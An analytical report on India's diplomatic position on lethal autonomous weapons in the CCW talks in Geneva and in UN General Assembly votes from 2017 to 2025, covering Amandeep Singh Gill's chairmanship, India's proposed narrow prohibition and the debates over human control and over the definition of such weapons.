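# India's diplomatic position on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN

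## The Geneva talks and Amandeep Singh Gill's chairmanship, 2017–18

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms, and have agreed on principles but no binding rules. India takes part as a military power with an interest in the technology, and has argued that a new treaty would be premature. An Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the first two years of formal talks, in 2017 and 2018.

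### The weapons, the law and the treaty

UNODA's *Emerging challenges*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office, shows that states have never agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In a collection that the office published just before the first formal session, UNODA (2017), Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave one common definition, a weapon that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". A ban based on this definition would cover some weapons already in service, such as missile defences, certain torpedoes and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit). According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018, which required complete autonomy and no way of terminating the weapon once deployed. A ban based on that definition might not cover any weapons.

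The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, whose rules on attacks bind the people who plan, decide on and carry them out. They must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack where the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and they must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break these rules (part of the duty of precaution). Davison's example of a problematic weapon was a mobile one that searches for targets over a wide area for a long time without human supervision. The commander who launched it would not know exactly where or when it would strike, and so might be unable to make the judgements the law requires.

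Diplomats took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework treaty. Its bans and limits are in five protocols, on non-detectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war, and the parties can add more to address new weapons. In an article that the United Nations (2018) published at the end of his term, Gill praised this modular design. He also thought it helpful that the CCW already included every country with established or emerging AI capabilities, among them the United States, China, Russia, Israel and India.

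The CCW works by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. This probably helps keep states in the CCW, since none of them can be outvoted. Each party in effect holds a veto, over procedure as well as substance. In November 2017, the British chair of the parties' annual meeting offered a revised agenda, but there was no consensus on it, and the meeting went back to the August version, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Supporters and opponents of a ban can both block a text they find too weak or too strong, but blocking leaves the law as it is, which suits only the opponents.

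The parties began with informal meetings of experts, chaired by a French ambassador in 2014 and a German one in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 their Fifth Review Conference, with Pakistan's Tehmina Janjua presiding, set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and named Gill as its chair. The group had no power to negotiate; its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the expert group behind the CCW's fifth protocol, by contrast, had authority to negotiate one. The sessions planned for April and August 2017 were cancelled because of unpaid dues and a UN rule that all funds for a meeting must arrive in advance, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Gill did not open the first session until 13 November.

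### How Gill ran the group

Gill was then India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. In his introduction to the UNODA collection, he set out the order of the group's work in advance. The group would first seek an accurate picture of the technology and its military uses, along with a common understanding of terms, and then move in the next stage to an "objective exploration of policy options". The November session followed this plan. Four expert panels covered technology, military effects, law and ethics, and cross-cutting questions, and delegations debated a "food-for-thought paper" that Gill had written. Among other questions, they considered whether existing chains of command could accommodate LAWS and who would be legally liable for them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

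According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the group had agreed by the Friday that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that its work should not hamper civilian research. Gill later called the conclusion on IHL an "important early assurance" but conceded that it left open whether further law was needed. He used the group's conclusions to set the agenda for 2018, which began with characterization of the weapons (the definitional issue), followed by the human element in the use of force, military applications, and policy options.

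Gill's summary of the debate set out four ways to approach a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and he did not press for any one wording. Delegations could separate relevant characteristics from irrelevant ones, or list them all and test each against technical, legal or security criteria. They could also start from the decisions that people hand over to machines, or from the effects they hoped for or feared.

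The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows that delegations disagreed widely. Some held that no existing weapon belonged in the discussion, while others held that the systems in question already existed. One presentation concerned an anti-tank artillery round with two submunitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors and strikes whatever target it detects. Nobody can abort the round after release. It had been in operation for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The group concluded that technical features alone might not be enough to characterize LAWS, and that it needed to consider the human element. Gill saw this as progress away from the search for a technical bright line, which he called an "elusive silver bullet".

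His main tool for the human side was a diagram that he called the "sunrise slide". It set aside the single question of whether a human is "in the loop" (approving each attack) and laid out the points in a weapon's life at which people act on it. Gill began with four of these "touch points", and by August the group had added one at each end:

0. political direction before development
1. research and development
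2. tests and evaluations, ending in the weapon's certification
3. fielding the weapon, training its operators and placing it under command and control
4. using it, or aborting its use
5. assessment afterwards

The scheme extends accountability to engineers, testers and procurement officials as well as the soldier who fires. One weakness is that a government could cite careful design and testing as human control even where, as with the anti-tank round, nobody can intervene after launch. Some delegations evidently anticipated this objection, since they insisted that spreading control across the touch points "does not mean a dilution of responsibility".

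### The guiding principles

At the end of August 2018 the group adopted ten "possible guiding principles". In shortened form:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any LAWS.
- (b) Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, across the weapon's whole life cycle, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
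- (d) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon they study, develop or acquire.
- (e) They should consider physical security, protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapon.
- (f) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (g) States should consider how the technology might help in upholding IHL.
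- (h) Policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology.
- (i) Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology or access to it.
- (j) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

The principles ban nothing, and the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The need for consensus also limited what they say about human control. Gill could publish a chair's summary on his own authority, and his summary, annexed to the United Nations report, records that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept and that many thought it necessary for compliance with IHL, though some saw difficulties with the notion. The principles needed every participating state's agreement. They use the word "control" only in the phrase about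 the chain of command, and the duty in (b) is one of human *responsibility*.

The ten principles became eleven in 2019, under another chair. Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group, noted that the new version added a single paragraph. Under that paragraph, (c), human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The thinking behind the sunrise slide thus entered the principles a year later. The parties adopted all eleven at their annual meeting, and France and Germany also presented them as a political declaration. The Carnegie Endowment credits India, as chair in 2017, with leading the group to the eleven principles, but the group under Gill produced ten, in 2018. Gill joined the UN that year and later became its envoy on technology, according to Boston Global Forum's *Amandeep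 Gill*.

### Those who wanted more, and those who wanted less

Many delegations wanted something stronger. Dawn reported that 22 countries, mostly with smaller military budgets, were calling for an outright ban by the end of the first session. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, judged that a majority of states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. The following April, Human Rights Watch (2018) counted more speakers for a binding instrument and a ban than for any other concrete outcome. Acheson and Human Rights Watch both campaign for a ban. The official report gives no numbers, but it reproduces a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile for a mandate to negotiate an instrument ensuring "meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany suggested an intermediate step, a mandate to agree on options for an "Outcome Document".

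Other delegations held that IHL already covered autonomous weapons and did not need adapting. Some wanted to keep the existing mandate, and one suggestion was to cut the group's time in 2019 from ten days to five. The United States filed a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology. With delegations divided, the group agreed to recommend another ten days of talks, under a mandate worded almost the same as the existing one.

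Campaigners had wanted a new protocol by the end of 2019. "Governments are not moving fast enough", said Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch (Common Dreams, 2017), and his organisation said that some of those "preaching patience, prudence, and caution" were rushing to field autonomous weapons. Campaigners criticised governments more than the chair. In *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Wareham (2017) thanked Gill on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for engaging with the campaign.

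Gill defended the pace of the talks in public. Before the first session, he told reporters that legislating a ban would be easy, but "rushing ahead in a very complex subject is not wise", as quoted in The Defense Post's *Killer robots?*. When the session closed, he said, "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." In the United Nations article, he argued that multilateral forums by their nature need to build common ground patiently, however fast the technology moves.

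The campaigners' most persuasive answer concerned definitions. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reported daily from the talks, argued that it was enough to begin by describing an autonomous weapon as one that operates without human control over the selection and engagement of targets. Finer distinctions could wait for the drafting. The group partly accepted this, since delegations felt that the lack of an agreed definition should not hold up discussion. Moving from discussion to negotiation, however, required the consent of the states that opposed it.

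### Whether the chairmanship served India

*India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, a New Delhi think tank that India's defence ministry funds, presents Gill's chairmanship as a way for India to stay involved in "shaping norms which do not compromise its own security imperatives". This is an analyst's inference about India's interests, and it needs checking against what Gill did.

India's national position, as MP-IDSA and the Carnegie Endowment describe it, is that IHL applies to LAWS, that humans must answer for what machines do, that regulation should not stigmatize dual-use technology, and that the CCW is the right forum because it balances military necessity with humanitarian concern. Principles (a), (b), (i) and (j) cover nearly all of these points. The balance in (j) also echoes Gill's introduction of November 2017, though the phrase is standard CCW language. A line on the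 sunrise slide indicated that national frameworks could cover every touch point while international regulation might reach only some of them, a view that would suit any government wary of a treaty.

The timing weakens the inference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that India spoke as a delegation in its own right on 13 November 2017. India spoke again in April 2018, but it filed no national working paper in either year. The Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of developing states to which India belongs, filed one in each year, and in 2018 it called for a legally binding instrument. India set out its own case at length only later, notably in a 2025 working paper. The principles may therefore resemble India's position because India later adopted as its platform a text that everyone had already accepted, including Austria and Brazil, which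 wanted a treaty.

Gill wrote in December 2018 that states could build any of the four policy options before them, including "a possible legally binding constraint", on the principles and the group's other findings. India, however, has since favoured using the principles as the basis for a political declaration.

As chair, Gill could write the discussion paper, invite the panellists, propose the order of business and draft the conclusions, but he could not widen the mandate, call a vote or adopt text over one state's objection. He also did not fully control the agenda, because the parties had agreed in 2016 that the group should take up characteristics, a working definition and the application of IHL. Leaving policy options until last suited governments that were in no hurry, including India's. It is hard to show that this changed the result, because an Austrian chair would have had the same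 mandate and faced the same vetoes.

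## India's case against a new treaty, and the replies

India has not permanently ruled out a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but it argues that states should first agree on how to define them, and that international humanitarian law governs them in the meantime. By 2025 it was also proposing a narrow prohibition of its own.

### India's words on a binding instrument

In March 2023 India backed "the approach of a political declaration" based on the eleven guiding principles of 2019 (Ray, 2023, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*). A year later, in a statement with the same title, Ray (2024) told the group that India "favours legally binding instruments" in arms control as a matter of principle, but that for LAWS "much more work is required before meaningful negotiations can commence". Meanwhile India could support a "politically binding instrument",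 meaning a public commitment that creates no legal duty. Ray repeated the offer in August 2024 but left out the sentence about a treaty. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, India (2024) declined to "prejudge the outcome" of the group's work.

By 2025 the group was editing the rolling text, a draft of elements for a possible instrument that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had introduced the year before. In March, India proposed line-by-line changes to "the instrument" and supported a prohibition on some weapons (*Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS*, 2025). The group's mandate left the nature of the instrument open, so this did not commit India to a treaty. India's working paper of 16 May refers to a "framework" and takes no position on whether it should be binding. Over two years, India had moved from arguing for a declaration to proposing changes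 to rules whose legal form was undecided.

India did not say in any of these statements how much work would be enough, beyond agreement on definitions. It has been less hesitant about outer space, where its Ministry of External Affairs looks forward to "an early start" of negotiations on a binding instrument. Its reluctance over LAWS is therefore not a general objection to arms treaties.

### The reasons India gives

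Definitions come first in most of India's statements. Ray said in August 2024 that consensus on them "must be the priority", and in November India argued that agreement would be more likely if proposals dealt with real-life situations. India also holds that existing law already applies while states deliberate. Ray said the guiding principles and the group's reports contain "a powerful norm" that IHL's prohibitions and limits apply to these weapons too.

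Ray told the group in 2023 that emerging technologies had transformed India's economy and that a "catch-all" condemnation of them would be counter-productive. India also argues that these technologies could reduce civilian deaths by making targeting more precise.

India also defends the CCW as the forum by arguing that IHL, not human rights law, governs the military use of these technologies. In March 2024, Ray warned against "parallel sets of rules" made elsewhere. He noted that armed forces were already using weapons with autonomous features on an unprecedented scale, and concluded that any credible restriction had to take this into account. Campaigners cite the use of these weapons in the same wars as a reason to act quickly.

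Carnegie Endowment analysts offer a further argument, which does not appear in India's statements, for seeing India's preference for a political instrument as a first step. They argue that such an instrument might prepare the way for a treaty, as a 1963 UN declaration on outer space preceded the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and that a treaty concluded too early might attract few of the states that matter.

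### The working paper of May 2025

India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes technology as "value-neutral", neither legal nor illegal in itself. India concludes from this that rules should cover a weapon's use and effects, not its components. Sensors and software have civilian uses, and India does not want arms rules to restrict access to them.

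India then narrows the class of weapons:

- The weapon must be lethal, both in its design and in the way a force uses it.
- It must be designed for use against humans, because in India's view the legal and ethical questions arise mainly from delegating life-and-death decisions to machines.
- It must be fully autonomous, with a human "out of the loop" while it identifies, selects and engages a target. India treats the three functions as cumulative. If a person approves or supervises any one of them, the weapon falls outside the rules.
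- Weapons already in use with a human in the loop, or on the loop (watching and able to stop an attack), do not count.
- "Uncrewed vehicles should also be excluded from the scope."

For the weapons that remain, India accepts the two-tier approach of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Seven European states, including France and Germany, had proposed a version of it in 2022. India's first tier would prohibit the use of "fully autonomous LAWS which cannot be used in compliance with IHL". Its second tier would consist of "appropriate regulations" that the group has yet to identify and that each state would apply "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Safeguards including automatic deactivation, testing and certification, operator training and cyber security would be voluntary.

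It is unclear what the second tier would contain. If weapons with a human in or on the loop are out of scope, it would cover only fully autonomous weapons that can be used lawfully. Yet in March 2025 India had described this tier as weapons with "elements or characteristics of autonomy", which seems to describe the systems its definition excludes.

Support for two tiers is thus a weak sign of agreement. Human Rights Watch also welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations, but it wants both tiers to cover far more (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

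### Two weapons under India's tests

A loitering munition that homes in on an enemy radar's signal and dives into the radar can be compared with a small drone that searches a district for enemy fighters and kills those it finds, with no operator in contact.

| India's test | Radar-hunting munition | Person-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal by design and in use | Doubtful: it is built to destroy equipment, though the radar's crew may die | Yes |
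| Designed for use against humans | No | Yes |
| No human in or on the loop | Yes, if nobody can stop it after launch | Yes |
| Not an uncrewed vehicle | Unclear | No, on a literal reading |
| Covered by the rules? | No | Depends on the last test |

The munition's target rules it out, even if it flies for hours without supervision. The drone is what most people imagine when they hear of killer robots, and it meets every criterion except the last. Read literally, the sentence on uncrewed vehicles would exclude the drone and most other plausible LAWS, and the prohibition would apply to little more than missiles and fixed guns.

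India's explanation in March 2025 supports a milder reading. Its diplomats said that drones and remotely piloted vehicles had been in service for years with some autonomy but did not "meet the threshold of LAWS". On this reasoning, India excludes ordinary drones because a person still plays a part, and its prohibition would cover a drone that did meet the threshold. India probably means this, since the prohibition would otherwise cover almost nothing. But the working paper states the exclusion without the reason, and a government that wanted to keep a drone that met the threshold could rely on the wording.

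Even on the milder reading, the prohibition covers the drone only if it *cannot* be used in compliance with IHL. Using a drone that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians is already unlawful, because such a weapon is indiscriminate. The ban would not cover a drone that can distinguish them, or one that a commander sends only where there are no civilians. India's first tier therefore prohibits nothing that is now lawful. It could still be of some use, since governments would have agreed publicly that the rule applies to autonomous weapons and could write it into military manuals. But because India limits the rule to use, states could continue to develop and stockpile the weapons.

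The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is an example of a stronger prohibition. Meghna Pradhan, an analyst at MP-IDSA, cites it in India's favour because it forbids the weapon without restricting lasers or smart optics. Her point about components is fair, but the protocol bans the weapon because of what it is designed to do, and a state cannot justify using it by showing that a particular attack would otherwise have been lawful.

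### Whether existing law is enough

Treaty supporters agree that IHL applies, but object that its general duties leave too much for each government to settle alone. For example, IHL does not specify how long a weapon may search, or over how wide an area, before the commander's original judgement is out of date. Specific limits on targets, duration and area would address this. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

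They also argue that there is a gap in accountability, because IHL places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The person who launched the weapon may not have foreseen what it would strike, and the programmer did not order the attack. India answers that ultimate responsibility "will always rest with the human operator/user", but a court may be slow to convict a soldier for a strike he could not have foreseen. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. Another option is to hold the state responsible, but India asks the group not to prejudge that question while other UN bodies are discussing it.

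India argues that binding duties before deployment would be "hard to realize obligations" that would stigmatise technology and stall innovation. It asked the group to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the rolling text's section on reducing risks. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected to wording that separated such measures from states' legal obligations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review new weapons, but India is not a party to that protocol.

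Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. India formally differs from them by supporting a prohibition and some regulation. Pradhan places India among the states that favour regulation, while noting that it leans towards the view that existing law is enough. In practice the difference is small, because the ban India supports restates existing law and its proposed safeguards are voluntary.

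Austria's point about national interpretations is the hardest for India to answer. In 2023, Ray himself stressed the importance of "uniformity" in how states understand and interpret the group's concepts. Leaving each state to apply the rules according to its own policies would make uniformity less likely.

### How wide the definition should be

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This wording does not require the target to be a person. In August 2026, France argued that a definition should cover weapons that damage objects as well as those that kill, and that IHL contains no concept of lethality, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging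 Technologies* (2026).

The ICRC was concerned about a clause that exempted weapons when people had chosen the "specific target or specific group of targets". If "tanks" counted as a specific group, a commander could release a weapon against tanks in general and let it select which to hit, and the rules would not apply to it. Brazil raised the case of a munition that is aimed at one specific target but circles for hours or days before it attacks, by which time civilians might have arrived. Brazil therefore wanted the exemption to apply only if people also chose the time and circumstances of the strike.

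These cases expose a weakness in India's test of whether a weapon is designed for use against humans. The radar-hunting munition raises little concern about a machine choosing a particular person to kill, but it can still kill a family living beside the radar. The rules of proportionality and precaution exist to prevent that kind of harm, and they matter just as much when the intended target is a machine. India bases the exclusion on human dignity, which covers the ethical problem but leaves out much of the legal one.

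India replies that the group's mandate concerns *lethal* weapons, a point the United States, Russia and China have also made. In August 2026 an Indian delegate insisted on adding "with lethal force" to the definition, and in return offered to drop a paragraph on lethality that had divided delegations. The delegate said the definition should be neither so narrow that it leaves loopholes nor so broad that states lose sight of the main weapons of concern. India also worried that the phrase "technological components" would cover dual-use goods that are not weapons. That worry seems reasonable, but a clause protecting civilian research would address it without limiting the rules to weapons aimed at people.

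Pakistan gave the most direct answer to India's demand that definitions come first. Its delegate said that no instrument under the CCW began with "a perfect description of its subject matter", and that states refine such descriptions as they negotiate. This is a good argument, but it does not remove India's difficulty that once negotiations begin, a state cannot know which of its weapons the final text will cover.

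### Human judgement and human control

In March 2025 India asked the group to delete "human control" throughout the rolling text and keep only "human judgement". Its diplomats called both terms subjective but considered judgement broader, covering command, control and oversight. They added that control could be exercised by other means, such as software.

On 2 September 2025 India (2025) objected to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The group had agreed on the importance of human judgement in 2019 and on the term "control" in 2023, but separately. India argued that joining them created a new concept that states would interpret differently and that might impose unclear duties on designers and commanders. India was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase, but said that it did not require continuous human involvement and that "prior decisions at design, programming,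 and mission-planning stages" should be able to satisfy it.

Treaty supporters' strongest reply is that people design and program every autonomous weapon, so if those decisions alone can satisfy the requirement, every such weapon meets it, including the person-hunting drone. Supporters do not need to show that a person must steer the weapon throughout. A commander exercises judgement before the attack, and control allows that judgement to affect what happens afterwards. Control might consist of a time limit, a boundary on the map or a means of recall.

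Human Rights Watch adds that control is meaningful only if the people responsible can predict and explain what the weapon will do, and it asked the chair to restore a deleted line to that effect. India considers traceability and explainability important but too subjective to be obligations, and in March 2025 it had suggested moving them to the list of measures that states are encouraged to take.

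India's two positions on design are also hard to reconcile. In March it told the group that applying IHL obligations to design and development "goes beyond the purview of IHL", and that the instrument should regulate only operational use. In September it wanted decisions made during design to count as human control. A state could then use design decisions to help meet its duty of human control, even though the instrument's rules would not apply to design. India can reply, as it said in March, that other international law still covers the whole life of a weapon. However, that law contains none of the specific requirements at issue.

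The gap has since narrowed. In August 2026 an Indian delegate welcomed the chair's benchmark of "human judgment and control" as the standard by which states would apply IHL to these weapons. But under India's interpretation of September 2025, the phrase might require little.

### What lies behind the position

Officials explain India's caution in general terms. Ray said that states "inhabit differing security realities". The working paper calls misuse by terrorists a "grave concern" and adds that governments should answer for aiding terrorism, without naming any. Analysts point to threats from China and Pakistan, past denial of technology to India, and India's arms industry, but India does not cite these reasons in these statements.

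Pradhan, whose MP-IDSA brief carries a disclaimer that its views are not the government's, explains India's position mainly by its neighbours. China is modernising its forces around AI and Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so India wants to keep its options open and avoid a framework that favours more advanced states. She compares this with India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. The comparison is imperfect because that treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on certain autonomous weapons could bind every party equally.

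The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, is a closer parallel. India has not joined it, and cited the defence needs of states "with long borders" when abstaining on a UN resolution about the convention (India, 2025). Officials were talking about mines, so extending their border argument to autonomous weapons is an inference, though a plausible one.

Pradhan also writes that India "openly opposes" legal gatekeeping of LAWS like that applied to nuclear technology. India's statements to the group ask for unrestricted access to technology for peaceful and developmental purposes. The memory of past denial may well shape this request, but the statements do not mention the nuclear precedent.

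Analysts and officials link terrorism to autonomous weapons in different ways. Carnegie's analysts see autonomous systems as a way to watch remote borders and prevent cross-border attacks, especially where an enemy jams communications. The working paper describes terrorists as possible users of the weapons. That risk would seem to call for firm controls on transfers, yet India lists action against proliferation among its voluntary measures.

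Carnegie's evidence of a growing industry shows that India values autonomy in its armed forces, but not that it needs the weapons its proposal would prohibit. The examples are a system for dispensing countermeasures, a towing system for artillery and an uncrewed SeaGuardian aircraft that India sent to assess a hijacked ship. None of them is a weapon that selects and kills people on its own.

The working paper's exclusions protect the systems that a military in India's position is most likely to buy: drones, loitering munitions aimed at equipment, and weapons with a supervising operator. This fits the analysts' account, but it also follows from India's stated view that only machines deciding alone to kill people raise a new problem. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text which consideration came first.

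## India's UN votes since 2023 and the Geneva decisions of 2026

India can block a text in the Geneva talks, which work by consensus, but not in the UN General Assembly in New York, which adopts resolutions by majority vote. The First Committee, on which every member state sits, votes on disarmament resolutions first, and the full Assembly then votes on them again. States can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, whether preambular or operative (requests and decisions). The resolutions are not binding, but the votes record each government's position, which consensus talks rarely do.

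Austria introduced the first resolution on LAWS in October 2023, and a new one has followed each year. The votes of India and the United States moved in opposite directions over the first three resolutions.

| | 2023 (78/241) | 2024 (79/62) | 2025 (80/57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 164, 5, 8 (First Committee) | 166, 3, 15 (full Assembly) | 156, 5, 8 (First Committee) |
| India | Against | Abstained | For |
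| India on the human rights reference | Against | Against | Abstained |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |

### The vote against in 2023

In its modest 2023 resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and civil society on LAWS and to report the following year. India voted against it in the First Committee, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

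Ray told the committee that the CCW was the appropriate forum and that its expert group should build on its work towards common definitions. He objected to broadening the discussion beyond *lethal* systems and to introducing concepts "on which there is no agreement let alone consensus, such as regional stability". He added that parallel processes would duplicate effort and resources.

India was the only state to vote against two of the preambular paragraphs. Even Russia only abstained on them. One affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, which was an odd paragraph for India to oppose because India says much the same about international humanitarian law. Ray did not explain the vote, but the reason was probably human rights law, since India opposed a similar paragraph on those grounds a year later. The other paragraph probably contained the reference to regional stability.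 India also joined Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea in opposing a paragraph that mentioned human rights.

India voted against the resolution as a whole but abstained on all four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly would do, including requesting a report.

India and Russia both wanted to keep the issue in the CCW. Russia's delegate also opposed any binding instrument or moratorium, held that existing law needed no updating, and argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, none of which appeared in Ray's statement.

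A state could prefer the CCW without voting against the resolution. The United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Poland all defended the CCW and voted in favour. The American delegate rejected a parallel process and thought it too early to negotiate a treaty, but said that the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group. South Africa, which considered the report costly and unnecessary, abstained on that paragraph and supported the rest. China, whose position was perhaps closest to India's, abstained. It would support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons once states had agreed on definitions, and it wanted the talks to stay in the CCW.

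India's vote was thus harsher than its stated reasons seem to require. The phrase about regional stability may explain why, though Ray did not suggest this. India has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders and may not want a UN process to examine how its weapons affect them.

### Geneva or New York

States that wanted the General Assembly involved mainly cited the CCW's limited membership. Indonesia pointed out that the CCW does not include every UN member, and Argentina wanted to hear from states that seldom take part in CCW discussions. Egypt blamed the slow progress in Geneva on states that resisted rules because they believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. Pakistan thought the CCW should develop a new protocol while other UN bodies took up the broader questions of military AI.

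Brazil, which had chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, described the disagreement without naming any governments. It said that some expected technology to outpace diplomacy and wanted a direct route to a treaty, while others, "entertaining ambitions to develop those capabilities", wanted to understand the systems before accepting strict rules. India's argument that definitions must come first would place it in the second group, whether or not it has those ambitions.

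One argument for the CCW is that its delegations include military, legal and technical specialists. India's complaint about duplication is weaker, at least for the 2023 resolution, which led to a report rather than a rival negotiation.

The larger difference is the voting rule, and two precedents came up at the same meeting. CCW parties had discussed a protocol on cluster munitions, but other governments concluded a convention through a separate negotiation, the Oslo process. Brazil stayed out because it objected to a process parallel to the CCW. Cuba complained that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a "premature vote" before the negotiations were finished. India abstained that day on the resolutions supporting both treaties and on the one supporting the landmine ban.

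These cases show how supporters of a treaty can go ahead without the states that object. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would not bind India unless it joined, but it could still become the standard by which other governments judged Indian weapons, and India would have had less say in the wording. This gives India a practical reason to defend the CCW, besides the balance between military and humanitarian concerns that its diplomats cite.

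### The abstention in 2024

The 2024 resolution went further than its predecessor by providing for informal consultations on LAWS in New York in 2025, but India softened its vote to an abstention.

India's reasons had hardly changed. In its explanation of vote, India (2024) again called the CCW the appropriate forum and asked for more work on definitions. It abstained on operative paragraphs 7 and 9 because it thought "parallel mandates and processes" wasted effort. It voted against one preambular paragraph for including "contentious concepts", and against another because it did not consider the application of human rights law and international criminal law a matter for the First Committee.

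India has argued in Geneva that IHL, not human rights law, governs the military use of these technologies. It therefore disagrees on the substance, although the human rights objection on its face concerns only which committee should deal with the subject. IHL generally allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, while human rights law, which governs policing, allows officials to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. A government that used autonomous systems against militants at home or along a border might find the stricter standard hard to meet, though India has not given this as its reason.

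The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in the full Assembly on 2 December. India abstained again, as did China, Iran, Israel and six states on or near Russia's western borders: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Evidently, some governments that were not hostile to arms control were also cautious about the resolution. Several of the abstainers had a dangerous neighbour and, like India, may have been reluctant to limit weapons they might need.

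### The vote in favour in 2025

By November 2025, India had proposed its own narrow prohibition in Geneva. On 6 November it voted for that year's resolution in the First Committee. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

In its explanation, India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum, but no longer complained about parallel processes, missing definitions or contentious concepts. It noted with apparent approval that the expert group was formulating elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature".

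India's support had limits, however. It abstained on three paragraphs:

- **The second preambular paragraph**, which referred to human rights law. India again said that this was not a matter for the First Committee.
- **Operative paragraph 1.** India's explanation does not mention this abstention.
- **Operative paragraph 3**, which called for work in the CCW "with a view to future negotiations". India did not explain this abstention either.

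Of the 156 states that voted for the whole resolution, only India abstained on the human rights paragraph, and only India abstained on operative paragraph 1. India also abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations, as did Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea, which all then voted for the resolution.

Both India and the United States had long preferred the CCW, but by 2025 the American votes were almost the reverse of India's. The United States supported the human rights paragraph and operative paragraph 1, but voted against the paragraph on future negotiations and against the resolution as a whole. It also opposed operative paragraph 4 and two preambular paragraphs, all of which India supported.

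### Why India's vote changed

Three explanations are plausible: the sponsors changed the text to suit India, India became more flexible, or voting in favour had little downside for India.

India's thanks to the sponsors are the most direct evidence that the text changed. Other states' votes also suggest that it did. Six of the fifteen states that abstained in the Assembly in 2024 voted in favour in committee in 2025: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. These governments have little in common, so it is more likely that the text became easier for cautious states to accept than that all six changed their minds separately. The sponsors may also have narrowed the human rights paragraph, since India complained about both human rights law and criminal law in 2024 but mentioned only human rights law in 2025.

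Not every state welcomed the changes. The United States, Argentina and Burundi had all supported the 2024 resolution in the Assembly, but in committee a year later the United States voted against and the other two abstained. The sponsors kept the reference to future negotiations, the part that matters most to supporters of a treaty. They seem to have met India's concerns about process and scope without giving up the aim of negotiating a treaty.

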